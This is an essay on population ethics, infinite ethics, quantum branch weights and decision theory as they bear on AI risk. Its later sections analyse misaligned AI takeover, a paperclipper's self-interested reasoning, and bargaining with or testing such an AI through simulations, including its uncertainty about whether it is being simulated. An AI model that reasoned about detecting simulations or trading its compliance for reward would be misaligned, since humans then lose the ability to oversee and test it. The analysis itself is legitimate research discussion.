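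Cosmologists once thought that the universe might support unlimited computation. The best guess when Dai wrote was a limit of around 10¹²⁰ operations, after which no life or thought would be possible. Dai imagines two people from the time when the question was open, who each gave the two possibilities a credence of 0.5. Tom wants as many good lives as possible, however distant. Eve cares about herself, and mostly about the near future. They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve his entire $1 million. If it turns out to be vast, she will give him $100,000.

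Both of them gain from this. Say that a dollar does 1,000 times as much good by Tom's standards in a vast universe. His side of the bargain is then worth

0.5 × 1,000 × 100,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 49.5 million

in units of the good that a dollar does in a small universe. Eve expects to gain $450,000.

Many people are partly like Tom and partly like Eve. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed that a person who is unsure about morality should imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Dai noticed that the delegates could strike the same bargain as Tom and Eve. Delegates who care about astronomical waste would have traded their votes in small universes for votes in vast ones. Since we seem to live in a small universe, the other delegates would now be in charge, and a person who honoured the deal would stop worrying about the far future.

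Dai found that he still cared, and he became more doubtful about the parliament. But forbidding such trades could lead a person to choose one option when another is at least as good according to every moral theory she takes seriously.

The argument also has the same weakness as the counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Nobody made the deal, and unless vast universes exist as well as ours, Eve never carries out her side of it anywhere. Someone who commits only to the policy that looks best today isn't bound by a deal she would have made before learning what she now knows.

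*Beyond Astronomical Waste* pursues a more hopeful idea. If every mathematical structure exists, as Tegmark has proposed, some universes are far richer than ours, and computers in some of them may be simulating us. Dai suggests that our descendants might escape into such a universe by exploiting a flaw in the computer or a weakness in the simulators' psychology. Or the simulators might let them out from kindness, or because they wanted someone to talk to. Even without running a full simulation, beings in these richer universes could work out what we would decide, and our decisions might then influence them.

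Dai proposes that a superintelligence descended from us should investigate whether any of this makes sense before acting on it. It could not use observation to correct its mistakes, and one philosophical error might waste more value than our universe could hold. He therefore wants AI systems whose philosophical competence keeps pace with their other abilities, so that they can correct their users' errors instead of deferring to them.

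Our future would then matter more than it first appeared, as a means to something larger. Dai admits that the reasoning may resemble Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger extracts money by promising an absurdly large reward. One reader replied that people who care about richer universes should still begin by protecting this one, because they would need its resources to do anything else. In the near term, Dai's idea is therefore another reason to avoid extinction and to take care over how AI reasons.

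### Averages in a large world

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that a large reality need not make our future unimportant to people who care about average welfare, even though a few more good lives barely change an average over trillions. An axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better than others. Additive axiologies, such as total utilitarianism, add up a separate contribution from each life. Under average utilitarianism and many egalitarian views, the value of a life depends on who else exists.

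One of their examples starts with 10¹⁰ people at welfare level 1. We can leave things as they are, raise everyone to level 2, or create new people at level 1.5. If the new people number a trillion, we can compare a world containing nobody else with one that also has 10¹⁵ people at level 0, whom we can't affect.

| Option | Average if nobody else exists | Average with 10¹⁵ others |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 1 | 0.00001 |
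| Raise the existing people to 2 | 2 | 0.00002 |
| Add a trillion people at 1.5 | about 1.495 | about 0.0015 |

In the empty world, average utilitarianism favours helping the existing people, however many new people there would be. When the others are present, it favours the new people by a wide margin, as total utilitarianism does. Every average is now tiny, but the choice depends only on how the averages rank.

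Some algebra explains the change. If a background population of *N* people has average welfare *c*, adding *n* people with average welfare *x* changes the overall average by

*n* × (*x* − *c*) / (*N* + *n*)

When *N* is much larger than *n*, this is close to *n* × (*x* − *c*) / *N*. Dividing by *N* affects every option equally, so we can compare options by *n* × (*x* − *c*), the total of how far each new person is above level *c*. Ranking options by this total is called critical-level utilitarianism. Tarsney and Thomas prove that average utilitarianism approaches it as the background grows, and that several egalitarian views approach prioritarianism in the same way.

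Tarsney and Thomas also consider a view that ranks people from worst off to best off and gives each person less weight than the one before, by a constant factor. If the background population is large, this view implies that adding a single wonderful life, slightly worse than the best that already exist, can be so bad that no number of even better lives could make up for it. Tarsney and Thomas say this seems crazy to them.

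The real background includes the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived and, by Tarsney and Thomas's deliberately low estimate, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals since the dinosaurs died out. If people stayed on Earth for another billion years at present numbers, there would be about 10¹⁷ of them, a similar figure. A civilisation that spread through space with digital minds could contain far more lives, perhaps 10⁵². But the universe seems to be at least 100 times as large as the part we could ever reach, so if such civilisations are common, most of them belong to the background too.

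Tarsney and Thomas then calculate how much the present generation should sacrifice to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe. They assume 10¹⁰ people now at level 1, 10¹⁷ future people at level 2, a background at level 0 and a 50% risk. For a reduction of one in a hundred million, their rates imply these sacrifices:

| Background population | Welfare each person now should give up, by average utilitarianism |
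|---|---|
| None | 0.00000002 |
| 10¹³ | 0.00004 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.2 |

The last figure is a fifth of everyone's welfare, nearly the same as the figure under critical-level utilitarianism, which doesn't depend on the background population. The middle row uses a population of 10¹³ because that is roughly the number of past mammals when each is weighted by its lifespan and number of cortical neurons.

An average utilitarian could try to ignore the background population by counting only people in her causal future, those whom her actions could still affect. Tarsney and Thomas reply that we want to make the whole world better, not just the part ahead of us. They also show that two people who follow this rule can work against each other. Suppose Anna first creates either one person at welfare level 0, who will die before Ben chooses, or one at level −1, who will live later. Ben then creates either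 three people at level 5 or one at level 6. If Anna chooses the person at level 0, Ben won't count that person and will create the one at level 6, which gives an average of 3 by Anna's count. She therefore chooses the person at level −1, whom Ben does count, and he creates the three people at level 5, for an average of 3.5. Both would have preferred the person at level 0 followed by the three at level 5, which averages 3.75 by Anna's count and 5 by Ben's.

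If Anna creates the person at 0, Ben ignores him as part of the past and creates the one person at 6. By Anna's count, the average is (0 + 6)/2 = 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben has to include him, so he creates three people at 5 instead, for an average of (15 − 1)/4 = 3.5. Anna therefore creates the miserable person to influence Ben. Both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three at 5.

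Tarsney and Thomas write about people in one universe, but the formula can also cover branches. Someone who averages welfare over the whole quantum state, weighting each branch by its quantum weight, has an immense background population in the branches that split off from ours long ago. She should therefore choose almost like a critical-level utilitarian. If she instead averages within each branch and then takes the expected value of those averages, branching adds nothing to the background population.

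When the background population is large, the value of adding future people depends crucially on the average welfare elsewhere. In the calculation above, the future people were better off than the background. If distant civilisations had an average of 3, each future person at level 2 would contribute 2 − 3 = −1, and average utilitarianism would favour extinction, even though everyone in our future would have a good life. On this view, adding 1,000 of these happy people would also be worse than adding 100 miserable people at −5, because the first group contributes −1,000 and the second −800. Tarsney and Thomas do not treat such results mainly as a reason to reject these views. But it is hard to believe that whether humanity should survive AI depends on how well distant aliens are doing.

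### Infinite populations

Reality might also be infinite. In a 2011 paper on infinite ethics, Bostrom argued that this threatens any view that ranks acts by the total good. If infinitely many people are happy and infinitely many are miserable, there is no ordinary total to increase. Saving a billion lives leaves both infinities as large as before, so saving them seems no better than letting them die.

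One reply is that if our actions affect finitely many people, we can compare outcomes by adding up the gains and losses to those people and leaving out everyone else. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that average utilitarians could similarly apply critical-level utilitarianism to the finite part they affect, although they would first need to define the average welfare of an infinite background.

Others propose adding up the welfare inside a growing sphere and comparing which outcome's total stays higher. This method can compare some outcomes that differ in infinitely many places, but the result can depend on where people are, which most of us think is morally irrelevant. For example, moving infinitely many happy people closer together could make a world rank higher without helping anyone. Averaging welfare avoids infinite totals but gives no value to rescuing any finite number of people, because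 that doesn't change the average across an infinite population.

Another option is to give people or places weights that sum to a finite number, as the weights of quantum branches do. If branch weight is the right measure, infinitely many branches cause no difficulty by themselves. But each branch may contain an infinite space, and quantum mechanics provides no way to weight people at different places in that space.

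Comparing only the differences between options probably works for someone who judges a decision about AI by its effects, since those effects can't spread faster than light and seem likely to reach only a finite number of people. But it fails for someone who accepts evidential decision theory and thinks that infinitely many people like her are making the same decision. By her reasoning, saving a billion lives here is evidence that others are saving a billion lives in infinitely many other places, so the difference between her options is infinite again.

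## How far the outcome of AI is left to quantum chance

The calculations so far have mostly taken the weights of good and bad branches as known. In practice, people only have forecasts. These combine guesses about the weights with ignorance of facts that are the same in every branch, such as how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to get a powerful AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend.

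### Forecasts and branch weights

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.5 that alignment is easy, in which case humanity survives in 95% of the weight of all the branches that descend from today. She also has a credence of 0.5 that it is hard, in which case humanity survives in only 1%. Her probability of survival is

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.48

The forecaster is sure that humanity survives in either 95% or 1% of the branches, measured by weight, but she doesn't know which. Her 48% forecast is the average of those two possibilities, so it doesn't mean that humanity survives in nearly half the branches.

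Soares compares this to the speed of light. He thinks there is probably more than a one-in-a-billion chance that something can travel faster than light, but he doesn't conclude that one photon in a billion does.

A published estimate shows how much a single figure can hide. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone. One reviewer of the book put the probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at only 2.6%, by multiplying five others:

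- 0.9 that people build superintelligent agents
- 0.3 that ordinary training fails to align them
- 0.3 that better methods fail as well
- 0.4 that people don't shut the systems down after a near miss
- 0.8 that the AI is able to kill or disempower everyone

Whether a training method works is largely a fact about computer science, while whether a government reacts sensibly to a near miss may depend on who happens to be in office. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two steps about methods and the one about the AI's abilities turn out the same way in every branch, and that quantum chance entirely determines the other two. The reviewer should then have a credence of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.072 that the catastrophe happens in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of the weight, and a credence of 0.928 that it happens in practically none. Nobody could work this out from the 2.6% figure alone, and dividing the steps differently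 would give different shares.

Physicists can discover the weights in a laboratory by repeating the experiment. *Is the Deutsch Wallace theorem redundant* describes someone who starts with credences in several hypotheses about the chance of a result and updates them by the usual rules. If the result occurs in *M* out of *N* trials and *N* is large, nearly all her credence ends up on chances close to *M*/*N*. Humanity can't use this method to find its chance of surviving the first superintelligence, because it can't repeat that event.

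If only expected value matters, the forecaster can use her 0.48 without considering where it came from. Its source does matter to people who take comfort in the surviving branches, or who care what share of the branches survives.

### Whether AI could kill everyone in every branch

People on LessWrong often talk about "worlds where alignment is easy", meaning possibilities rather than quantum branches. The writer who found little consolation in people whose branches split from ours centuries ago thinks this habit causes a serious mistake. He argued that AI could well kill everyone in every branch that descends from the present, and that most people on the site don't realise this.

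Another participant agreed that branches and possibilities are different, and that our ignorance about AI matters more than quantum chance, but thought it overwhelmingly likely that humanity survives in at least one future branch. Someone else pointed out that "nearly every branch" is much easier to support than "every branch", because a single exception refutes the second. The original writer conceded that he had picked a bad example.

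His critics are almost certainly right about the physics, because enough simultaneous hardware failures would stop any AI project, and the amplitude for them is not zero. One contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum imagined a branch in which the first few researchers to work out how to build a dangerous AI die of aneurysms, until the world notices and sets up a global government to ban the research.

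Such branches have extremely little weight. If humanity survives only in branches with a total weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³, and its survival is worth 100, those branches add 2.6 × 10⁻²¹ to the expected value of the future. A project that moved one billionth of the total weight from extinction to survival would add 10⁻⁷, nearly 40 trillion times as much.

Someone might still give special value to humanity surviving in at least one branch, however small that branch's weight. But if humanity is practically certain to survive in some branch anyway, this value gives her no reason to do anything about AI.

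### Luck and the course of history

How far the outcome of AI is left to quantum chance depends on whether small accidents can change it. Quantum events certainly affect people. Molecules in our cells jostle one another at random, which alters the timing of nerve signals and sometimes decides whether a neuron fires. One forum commenter guessed that if history ran again from the same starting point, other people would notice differences in someone's behaviour within weeks. Random events also help determine which genes go into each egg and sperm, so different people would soon be born. The commenter expected this to make societies substantially different within a few hundred years at most.

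Histories that differ in every detail can still end the same way. A tiny disturbance today can change which days in London are wet next July, but it won't make July colder than January. The contributor who imagined the aneurysms suspects that AI catastrophe may be like this. A slightly worse exam result usually doesn't change any important decision, and it would take very strange luck to prevent something like the industrial revolution.

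In the comments on David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), Matolcsi and Soares debated how far the outcome of AI is left to quantum chance. Matolcsi had proposed that people in surviving branches should reward AIs elsewhere for sparing humanity. This would work only if the surviving branches have enough weight.

Soares replied that the weight of the branches where people survive falls very quickly when survival depends on several lucky events. Each event with even odds halves the weight, so 75 of them leave 2⁻⁷⁵. He picked 75 because survivors with that little weight could offer all the matter in their universe and still not secure a single star for the people in the other branches. He used the number as a threshold, not an estimate, and guessed that if AI kills us, the branches in which the same people survive have far less weight than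 2⁻⁷⁵.

Soares considers someone who is evenly split between the hypotheses that our civilisation can bumble its way into solving alignment and that it is nowhere near capable of doing so. If the second is true, Soares wouldn't be shocked if the branches where we die outweighed the others by a factor of around 2⁷⁵. That would only mean that we weren't "just a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm" away from surviving.

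His answer also depends on when the surviving branches separate from the doomed ones.

| Time of separation | Are 75 lucky events enough to save humanity? |
|---|---|
| When people can already hear the AI's factories approaching | Very likely not |
| 2024, if humanity was doomed by then | Probably not, but Soares is unsure |
| Fifty years before that | Very likely |

Fifty years is long enough for different people to be born, and some of them might handle AI much better.

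Matolcsi found 2⁻⁷⁵ far too low, even for five years. In his example, a nuclear attack on Taiwan halts chip development. Meanwhile, the president of El Salvador hears a good pitch for designer babies and legalises experiments, which work. Humanity could survive in many such ways, which have little to do with how hard alignment is.

### The value of one person's work

Matolcsi also argued that Soares's figure conflicts with his own career. If luck can hardly affect the outcome, then neither can Soares, because luck affects how much work he does. Matolcsi put the chance that someone as important as Soares dies, becomes seriously ill or loses his career to a scandal at at least 0.1% a year. He calculated that, on Soares's view, a year of Soares's work could raise the probability of survival by at most 2⁻⁶². That might still be worthwhile with so much at stake, but Matolcsi thought Soares should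 work on malaria instead if the increase were much smaller.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave a simpler version. Let *q* be the weight of the branches where a stroke of luck adds some useful work, and let *d* be the amount by which that work raises the chance of survival there. Then

surviving weight ≥ *q* × *d*

Greenblatt assumes that Soares's whole career reduces the risk of an AI takeover by at least one in 10 billion, since a much smaller effect might be a reason to do something else. He guesses that Soares is 35. A single quantum event 35 years ago could have decided whether someone like Soares was born, so *q* is about ½ and the surviving weight is at least

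½ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 5 × 10⁻¹¹

For a shorter period, he supposes that ten lucky events over ten years spare Soares an illness and give him one more week of work. In a career of 20 years, or 1,040 weeks, one week is worth about 10⁻¹³. Ten events with even odds have a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the surviving weight is at least

0.001 × 10⁻¹³ = 10⁻¹⁶

This is still nearly four million times as much as 2⁻⁷⁵.

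Greenblatt admits that the argument is a bit messy. Soares's work might be very useful or completely useless, depending on facts about alignment that are the same in every branch, and the figure of one in 10 billion is an average over both possibilities. That gives Soares a way out. Suppose he has a credence of 0.01 that the outcome is finely balanced and his career adds 10⁻⁸ to the surviving weight. He has a credence of 0.99 that the outcome is all but settled and his career adds less than 2⁻⁷⁵. On average, his career adds

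0.01 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹⁰

just as Greenblatt assumed. So Soares can have a good reason to work on AI while being 99% confident that luck will make practically no difference.

This is close to what Soares said in reply. He agreed that the surviving weight is well above 2⁻⁷⁵ in some of the cases he considers plausible, and said those are the cases that make his choices meaningful. Greenblatt's calculation refutes someone who is *certain* that the surviving weight is below 2⁻⁷⁵, but Soares claimed only that the weight is probably below that if humanity is already doomed.

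Another commenter thought Soares could justify his work even if one person's career makes no difference, just as people vote although a single vote almost never decides an election. Many people working on alignment might together achieve what none of them could alone.

### Splitting the timeline

If the outcome depends mostly on facts that are the same in every branch, people could make the branches differ more by letting quantum measurements settle major decisions, as the contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed.

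In the earlier case, exactly one of two strategies, A and B, works. Choosing A saves either every branch or none, while using a 50/50 quantum measurement to choose between A and B is certain to save half the branches by weight. The expected value is the same, so someone who only wants to maximise it has no reason to use the measurement.

A person might have a reason if she cares most about the first part of the weight to survive. The contributor compares her to someone whose whole family is in danger, and who cares at least a little that *one* of them lives, as well as about how many do. Say that she scores the future by the square root of the total surviving weight. Choosing A then has an expected score of

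0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5

and the measurement guarantees her √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

She might even split the timeline when one strategy looks better. If her credence that A works is 0.6, choosing A saves an expected 0.6 of the weight, while an even split still saves 0.5. By her square-root rule, the best plan is to follow A in about 0.69 of the weight and B in about 0.31. Its score is

0.6 × √0.69 + 0.4 × √0.31 ≈ 0.72

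compared with 0.6 for choosing A everywhere. The plan reduces the expected surviving weight from 0.6 to about 0.54, which is a large sacrifice for the sake of making sure that a good share of the branches survives.

This works only if she takes the square root of the *total* surviving weight. If she instead scores each branch separately and averages the scores, as in the square-root rule for risk and inequality, the split makes no difference when the strategies are equally promising.

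### Which decisions to randomise

The measurement has to determine something that affects the risk. Using it to choose the colour of every house would create branches with differently coloured houses, but AI would be about equally dangerous in all of them. The contributor suggests using it for decisions such as whether a large foundation should invest in an AI company.

A cheaper method would be to add quantum randomness to as many ordinary decisions as possible and hope that some of them matter. Elon Musk once asked his Twitter followers whether he should sell billions of dollars of stock, and the contributor would have liked him to use a quantum device to decide instead. Websites that supply random numbers and cryptocurrency contracts could also use quantum sources. The contributor thought such projects might need less than $10 million to start.

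In a similar proposal from 2025, everybody would agree in advance to consult a shared random number. If it fell in the top 5%, people would follow Yudkowsky and Soares's advice with less arguing and more urgency, and leave any AI lab that the pair considered harmful. If the number were quantum and people kept to the agreement, people in branches with about 0.05 of the total weight would be certain to try the pessimists' approach. But people who lost the draw would have a strong motive to ignore it.

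### Objections to splitting the timeline

One commenter on the original proposal noted that splitting also guarantees catastrophe in some branches. If people choose A and it works, nobody dies in any later branch, whereas if they let the quantum measurement choose, people are certain to die in half the branches by weight. Someone who thinks it good in itself that humanity survives at all should perhaps also think it bad in itself that a catastrophe happens at all, and the two might cancel out.

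The same commenter thought it astronomically unlikely that a split would determine whether any branch survives. There are so many branches that some will almost certainly survive regardless, and a single even split changes the weight behind each strategy by at most a factor of two. So the proposal makes more sense for someone who wants a substantial share of the weight to survive than for someone who only wants some branch to survive.

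Another commenter objected that quantum chance already affects nearly everything. In a long coin toss, for example, collisions with air molecules may decide how the coin lands. People who are almost evenly divided about a decision may well make it differently in different branches without any special device. The contributor replied that the quantum event has to happen early enough to affect the decision, and that accidents big enough to prevent an AI catastrophe would be weird.

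To make the reply precise, the commenter described a case with two fixed numbers, each a million binary digits long. People choose one of them, and humanity dies if it turns out to be the product of exactly two primes. Nobody can check this until much later, but the answer is the same in every branch. If *r* is the credence that a number has the fatal property, and the two numbers are independent, then:

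- choosing one number for all branches gives a probability of 1 − *r* that anyone survives;
- letting a quantum coin choose gives a probability of 1 − *r*².

With *r* = 0.5, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The commenter leaned towards accepting that a split would help in this case, but found it hard to imagine a realistic world with no other branching.

Another argument for randomness concerns goals that people are unlikely to reach by ordinary means. One commenter imagined that saving the world takes 500 units of progress, so a 1% chance of making 501 units is better than making 409 for certain. This is a good reason to take risks when things look bad, but it applies just as well if there is only one world.

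The proposal also assumes that many-worlds is true. If it is false, the measurement just picks one strategy, which does no harm when both are equally promising. The main drawback is that people would sometimes follow a plan they have good reason to think is worse.

### When randomness might improve the odds

Randomness could do more than spread survival across branches if every strategy that seems sensible is bound to fail. *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) takes its name from a puzzle in which Death predicts which of two cities you will choose and waits for you there. Reasoning about where to go doesn't help, because Death has predicted your conclusion, but a truly random choice gives you a ½ chance of survival.

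The post applies this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no signs of other civilisations. Perhaps they all reasoned much as we do and made the same fatal mistake. If about 100 civilisations died this way, the post suggests making around seven yes-or-no decisions at random, such as whether to develop or abandon particular technologies, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations. Our chance of survival would be at best about 0.01, which is still better than zero.

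The post acknowledges that following its advice and abandoning a technology at random might be fatal, and that if every civilisation did this, it could be why we see no others. It therefore suggests tossing a coin first to decide whether to randomise at all.

There is little reason to apply this to AI in particular. As the post acknowledges, AI alone can't explain the Fermi paradox, because an AI that destroyed its makers would probably spread through space, where we might see it. The lack of any visible sign of aliens is therefore weak evidence that all sensible plans for AI fail, and people with a reason to prefer one plan should generally follow it.

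## Cooperation and bargains across branches

Splitting the timeline does nothing for people in the branches that draw the wrong strategy, and the survivors in other branches cannot send them help. Some writers still think that agents who can never communicate can benefit one another by reasoning about what the others will do.

### Twenty similar players

The idea owes much to a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts it as follows. Twenty people each get a letter asking them to reply C or D without talking to anyone. A C adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19 players, and a D adds $5 to the sender's own payoff. Everyone cares only about their own money. If *k* of the other players send C, you get

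- 2*k* dollars for sending C
- 2*k* + 5 dollars for sending D

so D is always better by $5. But if all the players reason this way, they get $5 each, when they could have had 19 × $2 = $38 each by sending C. This is a prisoner's dilemma with twenty players.

Suppose the letter adds that the players think alike about such puzzles. In the extreme case, the other 19 are exact copies of you in identical rooms. They will send whatever you send, so you will get $38 if you send C and $5 otherwise, and C looks much better. Hofstadter called cooperating for this reason superrationality.

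The players don't have to be copies. Suppose your sending C raises by *r* the probability that each other player sends C. Sending C then gains you an expected 38*r* dollars and costs you $5, so it is worthwhile if *r* is more than about 0.13.

When Hofstadter tried a similar game on his friends, 14 defected and six cooperated. One of the six had tossed a coin, and another didn't want an international journal to list him as a defector. One defector had lain awake wanting to cooperate but couldn't get past the thought that his choice would not affect anybody else's.

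Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little on Earth, because we usually have better evidence about other people than our own choices. He imagines a 20-player prisoner's dilemma played by mail, in which a postal worker with long experience of predicting these games reads your card and tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own decision to cooperate then no longer gives you reason to expect more cooperation from the others. We have no such evidence about individuals in distant parts of the universe, so our own choices can still be evidence of what they will do.

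### A very large game

Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any reality big enough to contain very many agents, whether in quantum branches or in ordinary space. In his example, you care only about reducing suffering, and you live in a world where little suffering is left. You can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 by your standards, or create a happy society with art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value them. One of those agents lives in a world that is already full of interesting things but also has wars and loneliness, which she could relieve while giving up little. If she reasons as you do, your choice to create the happy society is evidence that she will choose to relieve the suffering in her world.

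In his simplest calculation, *n* agents with different values all make the same choice. Each can produce an amount *a* of value by its own standards, or an amount *b* for each of *k* others picked at random. If they all help others, an agent can expect to be among the beneficiaries of *n* × *k*/*n* = *k* choices, so helping is better when

*k* × *b* > *a*

When there is only one beneficiary, you should help whenever you can do more good by the other agent's standards than by your own, without giving your own values priority.

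Real correlations would be much weaker, but there would be far more agents. Suppose that 99.99% of them have never thought about any of this, and that a billion of the rest are each one percentage point more likely to cooperate if you do. You can then expect ten million more of them to cooperate. You will also have helped many agents who do nothing in return, but this doesn't matter, because the agents who help you needn't be the ones you help. (With quantum branches, weight would replace the number of agents.)

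If a player tries to do even better by following the rule "everyone cooperates except me", his choice is evidence that others will defect too. Oesterheld calls this player Dennis. Dennis's only reason for exempting himself is that he is Dennis, and a player called Dana has an equally good reason to exempt herself.

If the argument is right, someone deciding now should act on a compromise among the values of all similar reasoners, giving their own values no special weight. In practice, this means helping other value systems when doing so benefits them a lot and sets one's own back only a little, and promoting cooperation and moral reflection on Earth. More specific advice is hard to give because we know so little about what distant agents want. Oesterheld suggests that studying biological and cultural evolution could give us at least weak evidence about this.

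### The causal objection

All this assumes that, when deciding whether to cooperate, you should treat your own choice as evidence about what others choose. Causal decision theorists reject this assumption. They argue that your cooperation would at most be evidence that distant agents cooperate too. It can't change how many of them do, and whatever that number is, you do better by your own standards if you keep your resources.

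Choosing an action because it would be good news about your situation can be foolish. In an example from Yudkowsky, people who chew gum are far more likely to die of throat abscesses, but only because one gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Gum itself protects against the abscesses, and among people with the gene, chewing it reduces the death rate from 99% to 89%. Chewing gum is clearly the better choice, even though it is a sign of having the gene.

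Oesterheld replies that the two correlations have different sources. The gene influences the decision from outside, whereas superrational players agree because the same reasoning leads them to the same answer. He adds that someone who decides after studying the figures is no longer simply following a craving, so her choice may be weak evidence about her genes. This is a good reply to the charge that superrational players must refuse the gum, but it doesn't prove that they should cooperate.

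Schwarz concedes that in problems like Newcomb's, people who take only one box usually end up much richer, but he still thinks it is rational to take both. No experiment can settle the dispute, because if you cooperate with your copy and both of you do well, a causal theorist will say that your copy would have cooperated anyway and that you should have defected.

Causal theorists can still accept a limited form of cooperation. If you know that someone will copy you tonight and make the copies play tomorrow, you have a causal reason to commit to C today, because your commitment will make all the copies cooperate. Such a commitment can't influence distant agents who already exist. But under many-worlds, everyone in our future branches descends from people alive now, so a promise made today could affect what they do in all those branches. Oesterheld notes that the Everett interpretation therefore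 gives causal theorists a weaker version of his conclusion. It covers only branches that have not yet separated, including those where AI will go well and those where it will go badly.

### What a misaligned AI would want in return

An AI that has just taken over the world may reason nothing like humans, in which case the argument from similarity doesn't apply to it. Another possibility is acausal trade, in which two parties predict each other and each helps only if the other would. This can lead to an endless loop, since each prediction depends on the other. Oesterheld notes that programs able to read each other's code can sometimes escape the loop, but that people usually discuss such trade as something for superintelligent AIs.

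Matolcsi's proposal is a reply to Soares's 2022 essay, *Decision Theory Does Not Imply That We Get to Have Nice Things*. Soares's standard example is a "paperclipper", an AI whose only goal is to turn matter into paperclips. He says such an AI might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but only when cooperating gets it more paperclips.

To bargain with the paperclipper, people would have to make their decision to release it depend on whether it will later keep its word. They can't do this if they don't understand its mind, because a treacherous AI would look the same to them as an honest one. He compares people in this position to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, which an intelligent player has no reason to reward. If people understood the AI well enough to check its promises, they could probably build one that helped them without a bargain.

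Soares also considers people who ask the AI for half the reachable universe and offer it a hundredth of the universe as a reward. The AI would keep all of the reachable universe by refusing but only 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51 of it by accepting, so a reward taken from what the AI gives up can't make the offer attractive. Threatening to torment copies of the AI wouldn't help either, since Soares expects it to refuse blackmail.

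Matolcsi agrees with most of this and rules out threats on moral grounds as well. But he asks the AI for only one planet, and he wants the AI's compensation to come from the branches where alignment succeeded.

In his plan, the survivors in those branches simulate many worlds that are about to build powerful AI, and watch what a misaligned AI does when it takes over in a simulation. They give the AI ten real planets if it prevents anyone from building other dangerous AIs and changes its own code so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is simulated. If it harms people instead, the survivors stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

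An AI that takes over outside a simulation should be unsure which situation it is in. If its credence that it is simulated is *s*, sparing people gains it ten planets with probability *s* and costs it one with probability 1 − *s*, so it should spare them if

10*s* > 1 − *s*

or *s* > 1/11. Even a causal decision theorist could accept this reasoning, since in the simulated case sparing people really does cause the reward.

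An AI that cares only about its own survival might give up much more. Matolcsi would guarantee survival to a simulated AI that hands power to a successor aligned with humanity, give it a 50% chance if it merely spares people, and give it at most a 25% chance if it doesn't cooperate. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be simulated or real (*s* = 0.5), and would survive in the real world whatever it did. Its overall chance of survival is then 100% if it hands over power, 75% if it spares people, and at most 62.5% if it doesn't cooperate. Soares thinks such an AI would treat the offer as a threat and ignore it.

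He also thinks the simulations are a distraction, because a paperclipper cares how many paperclips exist in the real world, not how many copies of it have hopeful beliefs. All that matters is whether the survivors can offer it enough. Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that is willing to trade acausally, but doubts that the first AI to take over will be. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (DiGiovanni, 2023) gives some support to that doubt, arguing that acausal theories may maximise expected utility by their own standards, but agents who use them won't necessarily acquire more resources or be favoured by competition.

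### A price that suits both sides

Suppose that AI goes well in branches with 0.2 of the weight, and a paperclipper takes over in the other 0.8. The survivors give up ten planets, and the paperclipper gives up one to spare the Earth. The survivors value saving the inhabitants of a doomed Earth as much as 100 spare planets.

| | Good branches (weight 0.2) | Bad branches (weight 0.8) | Weighted total |
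|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclipper | +10 | −1 | 2 − 0.8 = +1.2 |
| People who pay | −10 | +100 | −2 + 80 = +78 |

Both sides gain if the paperclipper receives more than 0.8/0.2 = 4 planets and the people who give them up lose fewer than 400. But a total utilitarian might say that the rescued Earth is worth no more than any other planet full of happy people. She would then give up only fewer than four planets for it, so no bargain would suit both her and the AI.

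Matolcsi therefore expects the resources to come from people who, like him, don't want their friends and their friends' children to die, and would give up some planets to prevent it. They wouldn't need a majority, because a small group with its own share of the universe could give up the planets itself if the others let it.

The AI must believe several things before it accepts. It must think that the good branches have enough weight, that people there will keep the promise, and that they will pay in something it values. It must also believe that its own conduct makes a difference to the payment. If *q* is its credence that the survivors will pay as promised, it should demand

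price > cost of sparing people × (weight of bad branches) / (*q* × weight of good branches)

The main objections to the bargain say that one of these numbers is much less favourable than it looks.

### Too few survivors

The good branches may weigh far less than 0.2. Soares thinks their weight may be tiny if our branch is doomed, and Greenblatt's minimum for branches that separated from ours 35 years ago was 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

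The AI may also have to give up more than one planet. If it has to protect people, it may take longer to build the factories and probes it needs to spread through space. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. If expanding alien civilisations are competing for the same space, he thinks the loss could be as much as one part in 100 million. The table shows the minimum compensation the AI would need in each case, assuming it is sure the survivors will provide it.

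| Cost to the AI | Price if good branches weigh 0.2 | Price if they weigh 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 4 planets | 20 billion planets |
| A year's delay | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the survivors' resources | 4 times their resources |
| A year's delay, with aliens nearby | 4 × 10⁻⁸ of their resources | 200 times their resources |

Greenblatt's minimum may be enough to secure a planet but not a year's delay. He and Matolcsi both admit that trade becomes difficult when the surviving weight is around one in a billion or less.

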